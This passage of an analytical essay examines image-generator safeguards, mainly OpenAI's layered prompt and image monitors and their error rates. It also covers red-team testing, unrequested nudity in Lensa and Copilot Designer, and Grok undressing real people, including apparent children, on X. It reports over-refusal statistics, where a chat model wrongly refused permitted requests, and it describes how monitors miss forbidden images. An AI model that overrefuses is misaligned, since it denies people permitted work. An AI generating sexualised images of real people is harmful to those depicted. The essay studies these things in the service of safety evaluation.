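Jang's principle about employees is hard to apply consistently, since someone at OpenAI still decided to block a living painter's style but allow a politician's face. The opt-out list also leaves it to the people depicted to object, and they may learn of a picture only after it has spread. Jang expected some critics to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards, and thought the accusation unfair to the team's research. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who agreed with part of Jang's argument, called the change a notable relaxation.

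### What the chat model's refusals cost

In the 2025 system, the chat model could refuse to start the image generator. If it didn't refuse, one set of filters checked the prompt and another checked the finished picture. OpenAI measured the filters alone and then together with the chat model's refusals.

OpenAI used three sets of requests. The first came from outside testers who tried to provoke forbidden pictures, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. The second consisted of thousands of artificial conversations written to probe each part of the policy. The third contained text prompts meant to reflect real use. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates, and its last two rows split the outside testers' conversations by subject.

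| Requests | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat model | Acceptable requests refused, filters only | Acceptable requests refused, with chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Artificial conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Violence, abuse and hate | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |

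On the outside testers' requests, the chat model lowered the unsafe rate by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.5. On the artificial conversations, it lowered the unsafe rate by 0.6 points and raised wrongful refusals by 6.9. Among the requests designed to cause trouble, the tradeoff was best for violence, abuse and hate. The chat model nearly halved the unsafe rate in those categories, but the complete system refused a fifth of the requests that OpenAI's policy allowed. Jang had wanted to stop refusing this kind of borderline request. Perhaps the chat model was still refusing as broadly as it had before the policy became narrower.

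For the real-world prompts, the chat model made little difference to either rate. The wrongful refusal rate was 0.7%, which suggests that most users seldom had an acceptable request refused. The unsafe rate was 6.8%, surprisingly higher than the rate on requests designed to cause trouble. OpenAI describes the real-world prompts both as representative of real use and as examples from its safety categories, such as violence. The second description probably explains the high rate, because if the prompts were representative, about one in fifteen of all the pictures ChatGPT made would have broken the rules.

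### The checks in the order a request meets them

By 2026 OpenAI had changed the generator several times but kept the basic arrangement of checks. OpenAI first uses automatic classifiers to try to remove explicit and otherwise harmful material from the training data. The remaining checks act on each request.

The first check determines whether a request should reach the image generator. OpenAI used safety classifiers for this check in ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. It describes the check in version 2.5, released in September, as a language model that compares the request with the policy.

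A request that passes goes to a monitor, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to interpret its content policies and judge a prompt's purpose. It checks the text and any uploaded picture. Version 2.5 also analyses the two together, because a dangerous edit may consist of harmless parts. For example, a holiday photograph and an instruction to change someone's clothes break no rules separately, but together they may be an attempt to undress a real person. If the monitor flags anything, the generator does not run.

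Otherwise the generator draws the picture, and the monitor inspects it before the user sees it. This output filter is very different from Stable Diffusion's first safety checker, which compared pictures with 17 fixed concepts. A model that can check a picture against a written rule can in principle accept a swastika in a history lesson and reject one on a recruitment poster. Rules as narrow as those of 2025 need such a model, because a filter that only recognises the symbol has to block both pictures or neither.

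OpenAI adds stricter limits for users it believes are under 18, including extra protection against pictures that encourage self-harm or extremism. It does not allow children under 13 to use its products.

Pictures of children get further checks. In 2025, OpenAI compared every upload with known abuse images, using software from the child-safety organisation Thorn, and banned and reported users whose uploads matched. A separate classifier labelled each upload as showing a realistic child, a realistic adult or no realistic person, so that the system could refuse to edit photographs of children. OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 pictures, including 1,113 realistic ones of children and 919 of adults. It correctly labelled 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults. It missed only about 1% of realistic people overall, so it must have labelled roughly a fifth of the adults as children.

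OpenAI had tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. If 100 of every 1,000 uploaded photographs of people showed a child, the classifier would correctly flag 97 of them and wrongly flag about 180 of the 900 photographs of adults, or nearly two adults for every child. Ordinary uploads may contain fewer young-looking adults than the test did, which would reduce the mistakes. Even this ratio seems defensible, because a wrongly flagged adult only loses the ability to edit a portrait, while a manipulated picture of a child can do lasting harm.

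### How much each layer caught

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 reports how many rule-breaking images the prompt checks and the image checks would each have stopped. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks and generated 3,112 images from them. A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide which images broke its rules.

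OpenAI tested two modes. In the ordinary mode, called instant, the generator produces an image immediately. In thinking mode, the system first reasons about the request and can search the web. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden images in the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
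| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Using both layers helps a great deal. In instant mode, the prompt layer alone would have let through 156 forbidden images and the image layer alone 87, but together they let through only 27. That is slightly more than the 20 or so expected if the layers' errors were independent, so a request that gets past one layer is somewhat more likely to get past the other. In thinking mode, the two layers together let through 58, compared with an expected 56.

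Thinking mode produced less than a third as many forbidden images per request as the other mode, but the final unsafe rate was almost the same in both. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn a harmful request into an acceptable picture instead of carrying it out. The layers caught a smaller share of the forbidden images it still produced, perhaps because the model had already dealt with the obvious cases and the rest were hard to recognise. The repeated runs add some uncertainty, since a few difficult prompts may account for many of the 58 misses.

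Changing a request to make it safer can also spoil a harmless picture. For example, someone who asks for a battle scene for a history lesson might get soldiers standing in a field. OpenAI does not report how often thinking mode alters acceptable requests.

The results also depend on OpenAI's grading model. If it misses the same kinds of picture as the monitor, those pictures count as safe, and the layers look more effective than they are. OpenAI counted only what the layers did with the forbidden images. In instant mode, another 2,427 images broke no rule, and reporting how many of those the layers would have blocked would have given some idea of the false-positive rate.

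OpenAI also tested whether Images 2.0 would produce images containing dangerous information, such as infographics that might help a novice make biological toxins. An expert on biological weapons found a few of the results accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore wrote a separate policy for such images and had the monitor apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind and reports that it performed about as well as the equivalent checks on text, but gives no figures.

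### From version 2.0 to version 2.5

To test Images 2.5, OpenAI again used prompts designed to break its rules, and compared two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with version 2.0. The table gives the share of prompts that would have shown the user a forbidden picture.

| Category | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
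| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 1.93% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 2.54% | 1.69% |
| Help with wrongdoing | 2.45% | 3.27% | 2.86% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.53% | 1.64% |

The overall rate for Sunburst is a third lower than for version 2.0, but none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The categories are small. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean version 2.0 let four forbidden pictures through and Sunburst one. Those for extremism fit a set of 39 prompts, with one failure by version 2.0. OpenAI concludes that the new models are on par with the old one or better, which is about the strongest claim these results can support.

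Version 2.0's rate is also nearly twice what it was in April, when OpenAI measured 0.87% in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. OpenAI was using a different set of results in April and may since have changed the prompts or the safeguards, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the product got worse. Rates from two system cards therefore can't establish a trend, even for the same product.

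The test did find some significant changes in how the system avoided forbidden pictures. Sunburst gave an acceptable picture for 77.0% of the prompts, up from 75.2% for version 2.0, and blocked 21.9%, down from 23.1%. OpenAI marks a higher figure as better in both columns, but a system that already stops nearly all forbidden pictures has little room to raise both. An acceptable picture is usually more useful than a refusal, so the shift is probably a small gain.

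The balance between blocking a prompt and answering it with an acceptable picture varies greatly by subject. Sunburst blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and drew something acceptable for 10.4%. It blocked only 9.2% of the political prompts and drew something acceptable for 90.4%. Removing the forbidden part of a pornographic request leaves little to draw, whereas a political scene can often stay recognisable without breaking a rule.

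OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November, with faster generation and short animations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it, covering safety evaluations and safeguards. For versions 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI no longer reported how many acceptable requests its system refused. With the 2025 figures, readers could compare how much a layer improved safety with how many acceptable requests it blocked, but the later figures show only the safety improvement. The omission is strange because OpenAI had justified its new rules by the value of what people could now create.

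### Four billion images a week

The missing rate of wrongly blocked requests matters more as the service grows. People made more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's generators in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and 4 billion by November, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If OpenAI wrongly blocked 1% of requests at the November volume, roughly 40 million requests a week would fail. This estimate is rough because one request can produce several images.

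The true failure rate may well be below 1%. If the 0.7% measured on real-world prompts in 2025 still held, about 28 million acceptable requests a week would fail. In the test by Dai and colleagues, GPT Image 2 failed to produce a picture for 0.3% of harmless scenes, a rate that would mean about 12 million failures a week. Both rates come from prompts that broke no rule, so it makes sense to multiply them by the number of ordinary requests, although neither describes the present mix of requests to ChatGPT.

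Multiplying the 1.09% for hostile prompts in the same way would wrongly assume that every user sends requests designed to break the rules. The result would be nearly 44 million forbidden pictures a week. OpenAI warns that its test does not reflect ordinary traffic. Estimating the number of forbidden pictures requires knowing how many requests resemble those in the test, which OpenAI has not published. The table shows how much the estimate depends on that number.

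| Requests as hostile as the test's | Such requests a week | Forbidden pictures shown at a rate of 1.09% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 million | 436,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 million | 43,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 4,360 |

These estimates don't account for differences in how people ask. Many people who want a forbidden picture will ask for it plainly, which should be easier to catch than a prompt written to test the system. Others will keep trying, and at a rate of one in a hundred, a determined user will sometimes succeed. The table also excludes forbidden pictures that appear in response to harmless prompts, and OpenAI gives no rate for these.

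Still, the estimates help explain why a provider this large has to care about very small error rates. If one request in a thousand were hostile, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of the others would stop about 4 million acceptable requests a week. That is nearly 100 times the number of forbidden pictures that would get through.

### Finding abuse images with fewer false alarms

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, and offered it free to vetted organisations. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the classifier and new warnings in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of such images.

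Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number that show abuse. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, reducing false alarms from 800 to about 320.

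In this case, a better filter reduced one kind of error without increasing the other. It also left human reviewers with less flagged material to look at. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that such work can harm reviewers' mental health, and that children suffer again each time someone views the images.

But OpenAI made the estimate on pictures that users had uploaded, not on pictures that its generator had made. Generated pictures are likely to differ from uploaded ones because their prompts have already passed several checks, so those that remain may be unusual or ambiguous. The classifier has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated, and some early partners tested the classifier on other material. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children.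 At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the images flagged with high confidence were previously unknown abuse images. Neither result shows how many false alarms the classifier would prevent on the output of ChatGPT's generator.

OpenAI also published a model card, which describes how the classifier works and where it fails. Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed this because makers of such classifiers had previously disclosed very little. According to the card, the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed between two and a half and four times as large a share of the images of Black children. A classifier can find roughly the same number of images overall and still protect some groups less well than others.

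Such misses are hard to correct later because OpenAI's experts review potential abuse only after a classifier has flagged it. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that competing classifiers have similar gaps, but their makers don't publish the figures needed for a comparison. The researchers also note that OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data, so a remedy may require better image collections as well as a better model.

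ChatGPT's new warnings make false alarms more harmful. When the system detects an attempt to find abusive material, it removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer bans or a report to the authorities. A user flagged by mistake loses the conversation and access to the account as well as the picture, so accuracy matters more here than in a filter that only refuses requests.

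### Fake election images and other outside tests

OpenAI's tests measure how well it enforces its own policy, while outsiders often ask whether a generator will make a harmful picture regardless of the policy. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested whether six image generators would create false images about elections in the spring of 2026 and again in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real safety improvements.

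This is much less reassuring about the industry than OpenAI's figures are about its own product. On political prompts, OpenAI measured an unsafe rate of 1.06% for version 2.0 and between 0.35% and 0.71% for version 2.5. These percentages are consistent with about 280 prompts, so the improvement amounts to one or two pictures. Different definitions may explain more of the contrast than the small numbers do. OpenAI counts a picture as unsafe if it breaks the company's rules, which have allowed realistic pictures of adult politicians since March 2025. A picture of a candidate shaking hands with a donor could comply with those rules and still mislead voters if somebody published it as a photograph.

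A similar gap appears for other kinds of deception. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT Image 2 refused only 5.4% of requests for pictures with harmful uses, such as forged documents, although OpenAI reported that more than 99% of its hostile prompts for Images 2.0 ended safely. The figures are compatible because a system can respond safely without refusing, and the two groups used different prompts and rules. Even in OpenAI's September test, help with wrongdoing had the highest unsafe rate of any category for all but one of the models, at between 2.45% and 3.27%.

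OpenAI also relies on marking to deal with pictures that do harm only when someone misrepresents them. It attaches a record of origin to each file and, with version 2.5, adds an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks can help a newspaper or social network recognise a fake after publication, without OpenAI having to refuse a satirist who asks for the same picture.

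## Violent and sexual images that nobody asked for

Violent or sexual images generated from harmless prompts are the strongest evidence that objectionable output can be a malfunction. OpenAI's published rates leave these images out. Researchers can find them by giving a generator only harmless prompts and counting the unsafe images it produces.

The count has to allow for the judge's mistakes, which matter more as unsafe images become rarer. If the judge flags a share $m$ of the images, and $h$ and $f$ are its hit rate and false-positive rate, the true share of unsafe images is

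$$u=\frac{m-f}{h-f}$$

Suppose the judge catches every unsafe image and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If it flags 40% of all images, about 39% of all images are unsafe. If it flags 1.2%, only about 0.2% are unsafe, and even those could all be false alarms if the judge wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless images instead of 1%.

### Prompts from real users

I2P, the prompt set that several later studies of safeguards used, comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion*. The researchers searched for 26 words and phrases, such as "bullying", "drug use" and "nudity", on Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion pictures with the prompts people typed. They took the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each search and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts.

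Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity, rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic. Yet when the researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, two automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content. The researchers estimated the classifiers' false-positive rate at roughly 9%, so the true share would be about a third.

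Lexica's search compares the phrase with the pictures, so the researchers had selected prompts whose earlier pictures already resembled "suffering" or "nudity". The finding that a third of the pictures were inappropriate therefore can't be applied to ordinary harmless prompts. A prompt can also get a low toxicity score and still ask for something gruesome, because a description of a massacre may contain no insults. So I2P mixes requested and unrequested output in unknown proportions. It is good evidence that a list of bad words would miss most of the prompts that lead to inappropriate pictures, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get one unexpectedly.

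### What the web attaches to ordinary words

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing harmless prompts. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "Japanese body" for 50 countries and generated 100 pictures for each. The prompt is ambiguous but doesn't ask for nudity, and someone who typed it might expect a chart of average body sizes. A detector found exposed genitals in 35% of the pictures overall and in more than 75% of those for Japan. Only the nationality changed between prompts, so it must account for the difference.

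To find the source of the association, the researchers searched Stable Diffusion's training data for the 100 images closest to each prompt. They also repeated the experiment with their own method, which steers an image away from unsafe content during generation.

| Share of images showing nudity | Japan | Average of 50 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Closest images in the training data | 90% | 22% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | over 75% | 35% |
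| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with steering | 12% | 9% |

The proposed explanation is that if most web pictures associated with certain words are nudes, the model is likely to generate a nude when a user types those words. Nudity was more common in the model's outputs than in its training data on average, but somewhat less common for Japan, so the model did not simply copy the proportions in its data. However, a search for 100 images is only a rough guide to what the model had learned from more than two billion.

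The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had filtered out pornography, providing a comparison missing from Stability AI's model cards. In the country test, nudity fell to an average of 12%, about a third of its earlier level. For I2P's sexual prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures fell only from 35% to 29%. Filtering apparently helped most when prompts were not clearly sexual, although the new text encoder may have contributed. Across all of I2P, the rate was 40%, no better than before, as one might expect, since the filter targeted only pornography.

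Adding the steering method to version 2.0 halved nudity in the country test again, to 6%. The researchers nevertheless advised against removing every unsafe image from the training data, because their method relies on the model having learned what unsafe images look like.

### Lensa's portraits

In December 2022, users of Prisma Labs' app Lensa began to receive sexualised images of themselves without typing a prompt. The app used Stable Diffusion to turn uploaded selfies into fantasy portraits. Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter of Asian heritage, wrote in MIT Technology Review (2022) that 16 of her 100 portraits were topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. A white female colleague got only a couple of nudes, while a colleague with Chinese heritage got results much like Heikkilä's. Wired's *'Magic Avatar' App Lensa Generated Nudes From My Childhood Photos* (2022)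 reported the more serious failure described in its title. The problem was common enough that Prisma Labs' FAQ included a question about why women tended to get over-sexualised pictures, according to Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa's AI portraits*.

These customers had asked only for portraits, so they hadn't requested the nudity. The model may not have malfunctioned, though, because Lensa supplied the prompts and customers didn't see them. When Heikkilä told the app she was a man, it still produced some female nudes, but she also got pictures of herself fully dressed, several in a white coat. She suspected that the app used different prompts for men. If the prompts for women described revealing costumes, the generator was partly following the app's instructions.

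Prisma Labs said that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders and blamed the unfiltered web data behind Stable Diffusion. It told Polygon that AI was "holding a mirror to our society", a phrase Miltner (2024) used in the title of a study of the debate about Lensa. The country experiment supports this account of where the association came from, but Prisma Labs still decided which pictures to show its customers. A Stability AI spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the original model came with a safety filter that would have removed these outputs, and that Lensa did not appear to have used it.

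The safety checker, which screened images for 17 sexual concepts, made many mistakes but would have suited Lensa. If it had withheld Heikkilä's 16 topless portraits, she would still have had 84 others and would hardly have missed the ones withheld. It might have let through the 14 sexualised portraits that showed her in some clothing.

### Copilot Designer's car accidents

Microsoft had safeguards on Copilot Designer, an image generator built on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering lead who had no part in developing it, tested it in his spare time and spent three months trying to get its problems fixed. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In his main example, quoted in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024), the tool tended to add a sexually objectified woman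 to some of the pictures it made for the prompt "car accident".

The prompt "car accident" doesn't mention a woman, or any person, so this is a clear malfunction. Some of Jones's other examples are less clear. Quartz reports that he also generated teenagers playing with assault rifles, a scene that a user might well have to request. Jones did not say how often "car accident" produced the unwanted woman, so the example shows that the fault existed but not how common it was.

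OpenAI had found the same kind of fault in an early version of DALL·E 3. Prompts for a person enjoying a picnic, or for a close-up of a shocked face, occasionally produced suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women. OpenAI added a remedy before release. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he had found in Copilot Designer, although both products used the same model. He offered no side-by-side test, but if he was right, a provider could largely prevent users from seeing the model's faults.

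Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's efforts and had recommended its internal reporting channels. Within days, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), it blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), which had reportedly led to some of the disturbing pictures. The tool still produced violent car crash scenes. Microsoft also warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations.

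Blocking those phrases was a poor remedy for this kind of fault. Someone making a leaflet for either side of the abortion debate needed a picture without the disturbing content, but now got no picture at all. The threat to suspend accounts was also irrelevant to someone who had typed "car accident". A Microsoft spokesperson quoted by Neowin mentioned stronger filters and mitigating "misuse of the system", but Jones's main complaint was that the system produced disturbing images for people who had not misused it.

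### Was "spicy" a request?

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from prompts and can turn those pictures into short videos. Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for The Verge, asked it for "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys". According to Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025), she got more than 30 pictures of the singer in revealing clothes. The tool had four video settings, called "custom", "normal", "fun" and "spicy". Weatherbed chose "spicy", and the video showed Swift topless.

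RAINN's *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* quotes Weatherbed as writing that she had not specifically asked the tool to take Swift's clothes off. That is true of what she typed, but The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) describes "spicy" as a built-in setting meant to add provocative elements, so a user who picks it over "normal" has asked for something. Headlines saying that nobody had asked for nudity, or that no prompt was needed, left out the important step of choosing that setting.

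Weatherbed chose something suggestive, not nudity, and a dance or a flirtatious look could have satisfied that request. xAI decided what "spicy" would produce and whether it would apply to real people. In the "car accident" case, by contrast, nobody at Microsoft or OpenAI wanted a sexualised woman in the picture. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC, as Firstpost reports: "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design." Her description fits the setting well, but it is harder to say whether xAI intended the setting to undress an identifiable woman or had failed to make an exception for real people.

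A fair test would run the same pictures through all four settings and count how many results contain nudity. Nudity under "normal" as well would be strong evidence of a malfunction. The first stage of Weatherbed's test comes closest to this, because she had not yet chosen a setting, but revealing clothes on a pop star at a music festival are weak evidence. Whether the nudity was requested or a malfunction matters less for xAI's responsibility. The European Union has since banned such systems, and under that ban a user's request is no defence for the provider.

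### How rare are such images now?

Lensa relied on a model from 2022 and Copilot Designer on one from 2023, and there is some evidence that newer generators seldom produce unrequested violent or sexual images. When Friedrich and colleagues tested their generator on safe prompts in 2026, about 1% of its images were flagged whatever the training mixture, which is the level of the judge's own errors. OpenAI measured a rate of 0.7% for DALL·E 3 at launch, using prompts chosen because they tended to produce unintended suggestive pictures, so the rate for ordinary prompts should be lower.

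But Friedrich and colleagues tested a small research model, and OpenAI's figure is three years old. Many tests of the commercial generators of 2026 have used hostile prompts, and those with harmless prompts have mostly counted refusals. Most evidence of unrequested violence or nudity in these products is anecdotal. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, describes disturbing pictures that both assistants invented when a user asked them to repair a photograph but had not attached one. In the same month, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), the British security company Mindgard reported getting violent and sexual pictures from ChatGPT without directly asking for them, and OpenAI added safeguards. Mindgard was looking for weaknesses, so its finding is weak evidence of what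 happens to ordinary users.

A low average can also hide a high rate for certain words or people. Suppose one harmless prompt in a thousand contains words like "Japanese body", which produce a nude 75% of the time, and other prompts never do. The average rate would be 0.075%, far too low to stand out from the judge's errors in a test with a thousand prompts. Someone who often uses those words would still get many nudes. Heikkilä's colleagues could reasonably have concluded that Lensa worked well.

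People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's generators, so if even one in 100,000 were unsafe and unrequested, there would be 40,000 such images a week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, a tester would need to check about 300,000 images from harmless prompts and find no unsafe ones. An automatic judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 3,000 of these by mistake, and people would have to review them. This is a lot of work for a university group but feasible for a company of OpenAI's size.

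### Why safeguards should work best here

A safeguard against unrequested output avoids two of the main difficulties with blocking requested output, which are that users lose a picture they wanted and may reword the prompt to get it anyway. Someone who types "car accident" doesn't want a sexualised woman in the picture, so removing her makes the picture more useful and gives the user no reason to try to get around the filter.

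The provider can also simply draw the picture again. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 3. When its output filter detected a suggestive picture, the system sent the same prompt back to the generator and used the filter's classifier to steer the second attempt. In the standard form of this technique, called classifier guidance, the program changes the predicted noise at each step to

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,c,t)+s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(\text{suggestive}\mid z_t)$$

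where $z_t$ is the half-formed picture, $c$ the encoded prompt, $\sigma_t$ the amount of noise at that step and $s$ the strength of the correction. The last term points in the direction that would make the picture look more suggestive to the classifier. Because the program subtracts the predicted noise, the picture moves the other way. The user gets a picnic and need not know that anything went wrong.

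False positives block far fewer requests if the system draws a new picture whenever the filter flags one. Suppose that 1% of the pictures for harmless prompts are unsafe, and that a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the system refuses whenever the filter flags a picture, nearly 6% of harmless requests fail. If it draws up to three pictures and shows the first that passes, only about one request in 5,000 fails, and about one in a thousand of the pictures shown is unsafe. This assumes that the three results are independent, which is too optimistic for a prompt about swimmers, where the filter may flag every picture.

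Redrawing a blocked image can do harm when the user asked for the objectionable content. If the prompt asks for a nude and every attempt produces one, a filter that catches 90% of them will let one through within three attempts 27% of the time. Steering the later attempts away from nudity should lower that figure, but it makes sense for a provider to redraw when the prompt is harmless and refuse when it isn't.

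OpenAI's filter had to detect unrequested elements that might occupy only a corner of a picture. To train it, the company took harmless pictures and replaced a fifth of each with part of a suggestive one. It also made copies in which the inserted piece was harmless, so that the filter would not simply learn to detect pasting. On 64 difficult pictures, many with only a small offensive area, the original filter caught one. After this and other improvements, including checking several sections of each picture, it caught 50. On another test set, its false-positive rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. Refusing one harmless picture in ten would be intolerable, but that error rate might be acceptable if the filter only made the generator try again.

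Even so, the second picture can be worse than the first. *Safe Latent Diffusion* reports that when people compared pictures made with and without its steering, they rated the steered picture as equal or better in quality in about 63% of comparisons, and as an equal or better match to the prompt in about 60%. The TIFA tests by Yousaf and colleagues also showed a small loss. If a provider steers only after its filter flags a picture, that loss affects only a small share of pictures.

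## Grok: what users asked for when the limits were loose

The "spicy" setting indicated only roughly what a user wanted, but in the last days of 2025, people on Elon Musk's social network X explicitly told Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women and sometimes children. Grok often did. Grok, an AI assistant made by xAI, which owned X at the time, has an account on X. Anyone there can mention the account in a post with a question or an instruction, and Grok replies publicly in the same thread.

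xAI gave this account the ability to edit pictures in December. Before then, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain, someone who wanted a sexual fake of a real person had to find a tool, supply a photograph, make the fake in private and publish it somewhere else. On X a single public reply could do all of this, because the photograph was often already in the thread and Grok's account published the result.

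For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 messages that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those someone else had written the original post. Perhaps only a quarter of the messages asked for a picture, and many others asked ordinary questions, so these figures don't prove that nearly all the pictures showed other people.

### Counting the images

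The surge began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account published over 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had published in the previous nine days.

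The best-known estimate of how many were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok published over 11 days, starting on 29 December. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. CCDH then scaled both numbers up:

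$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000}\times 4.62\text{ million}\approx 3.0\text{ million},\qquad \frac{101}{20{,}000}\times 4.62\text{ million}\approx 23{,}300$$

The sample is large enough that the first estimate has a 95% margin of error of only about 30,000 images either way. The second estimate rests on just 101 pictures, so its 95% range is about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes could matter more. If the AI wrongly classed 5% of images as sexualised, the first estimate would be about 230,000 too high.

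CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. A picture that someone made of himself in swimming trunks as a joke would therefore count, as would one that a stranger made of someone without consent. The estimate of three million covers both kinds, so the number made without consent must be lower, though nobody knows by how much.

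Two other groups examined samples of their own:

| Counted by | Days covered | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 | sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | sexualised images of women | 41% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to decide which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their share, applied to all 4.4 million images, gives 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women, or about 41%. Bouchaud found that women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so about 43% of all the images showed a woman dressed that way. The two teams used different samples and classifiers but their results differ by only about two points, so CCDH's total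 is unlikely to be wildly wrong.

Less systematic counts vary far more. TechSpot reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share at 85%. According to Indicator, the company Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. CCDH's total averages 190 a minute, but Copyleaks counted only the image stream it was watching and called its figure conservative.

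The number of images showing children is the least certain figure. Bouchaud had an AI model estimate ages, then looked through the pictures of people who seemed to be 18 or younger and found 30 in minimal attire. Scaled up using CCDH's method, 30 in 20,000 would mean about 7,000 images, less than a third of CCDH's figure. The two samples cover different days, and both counts depend on guesses about age. Even the lower estimate would mean thousands of sexualised pictures of apparent children within two weeks.

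### The restrictions of January 2026

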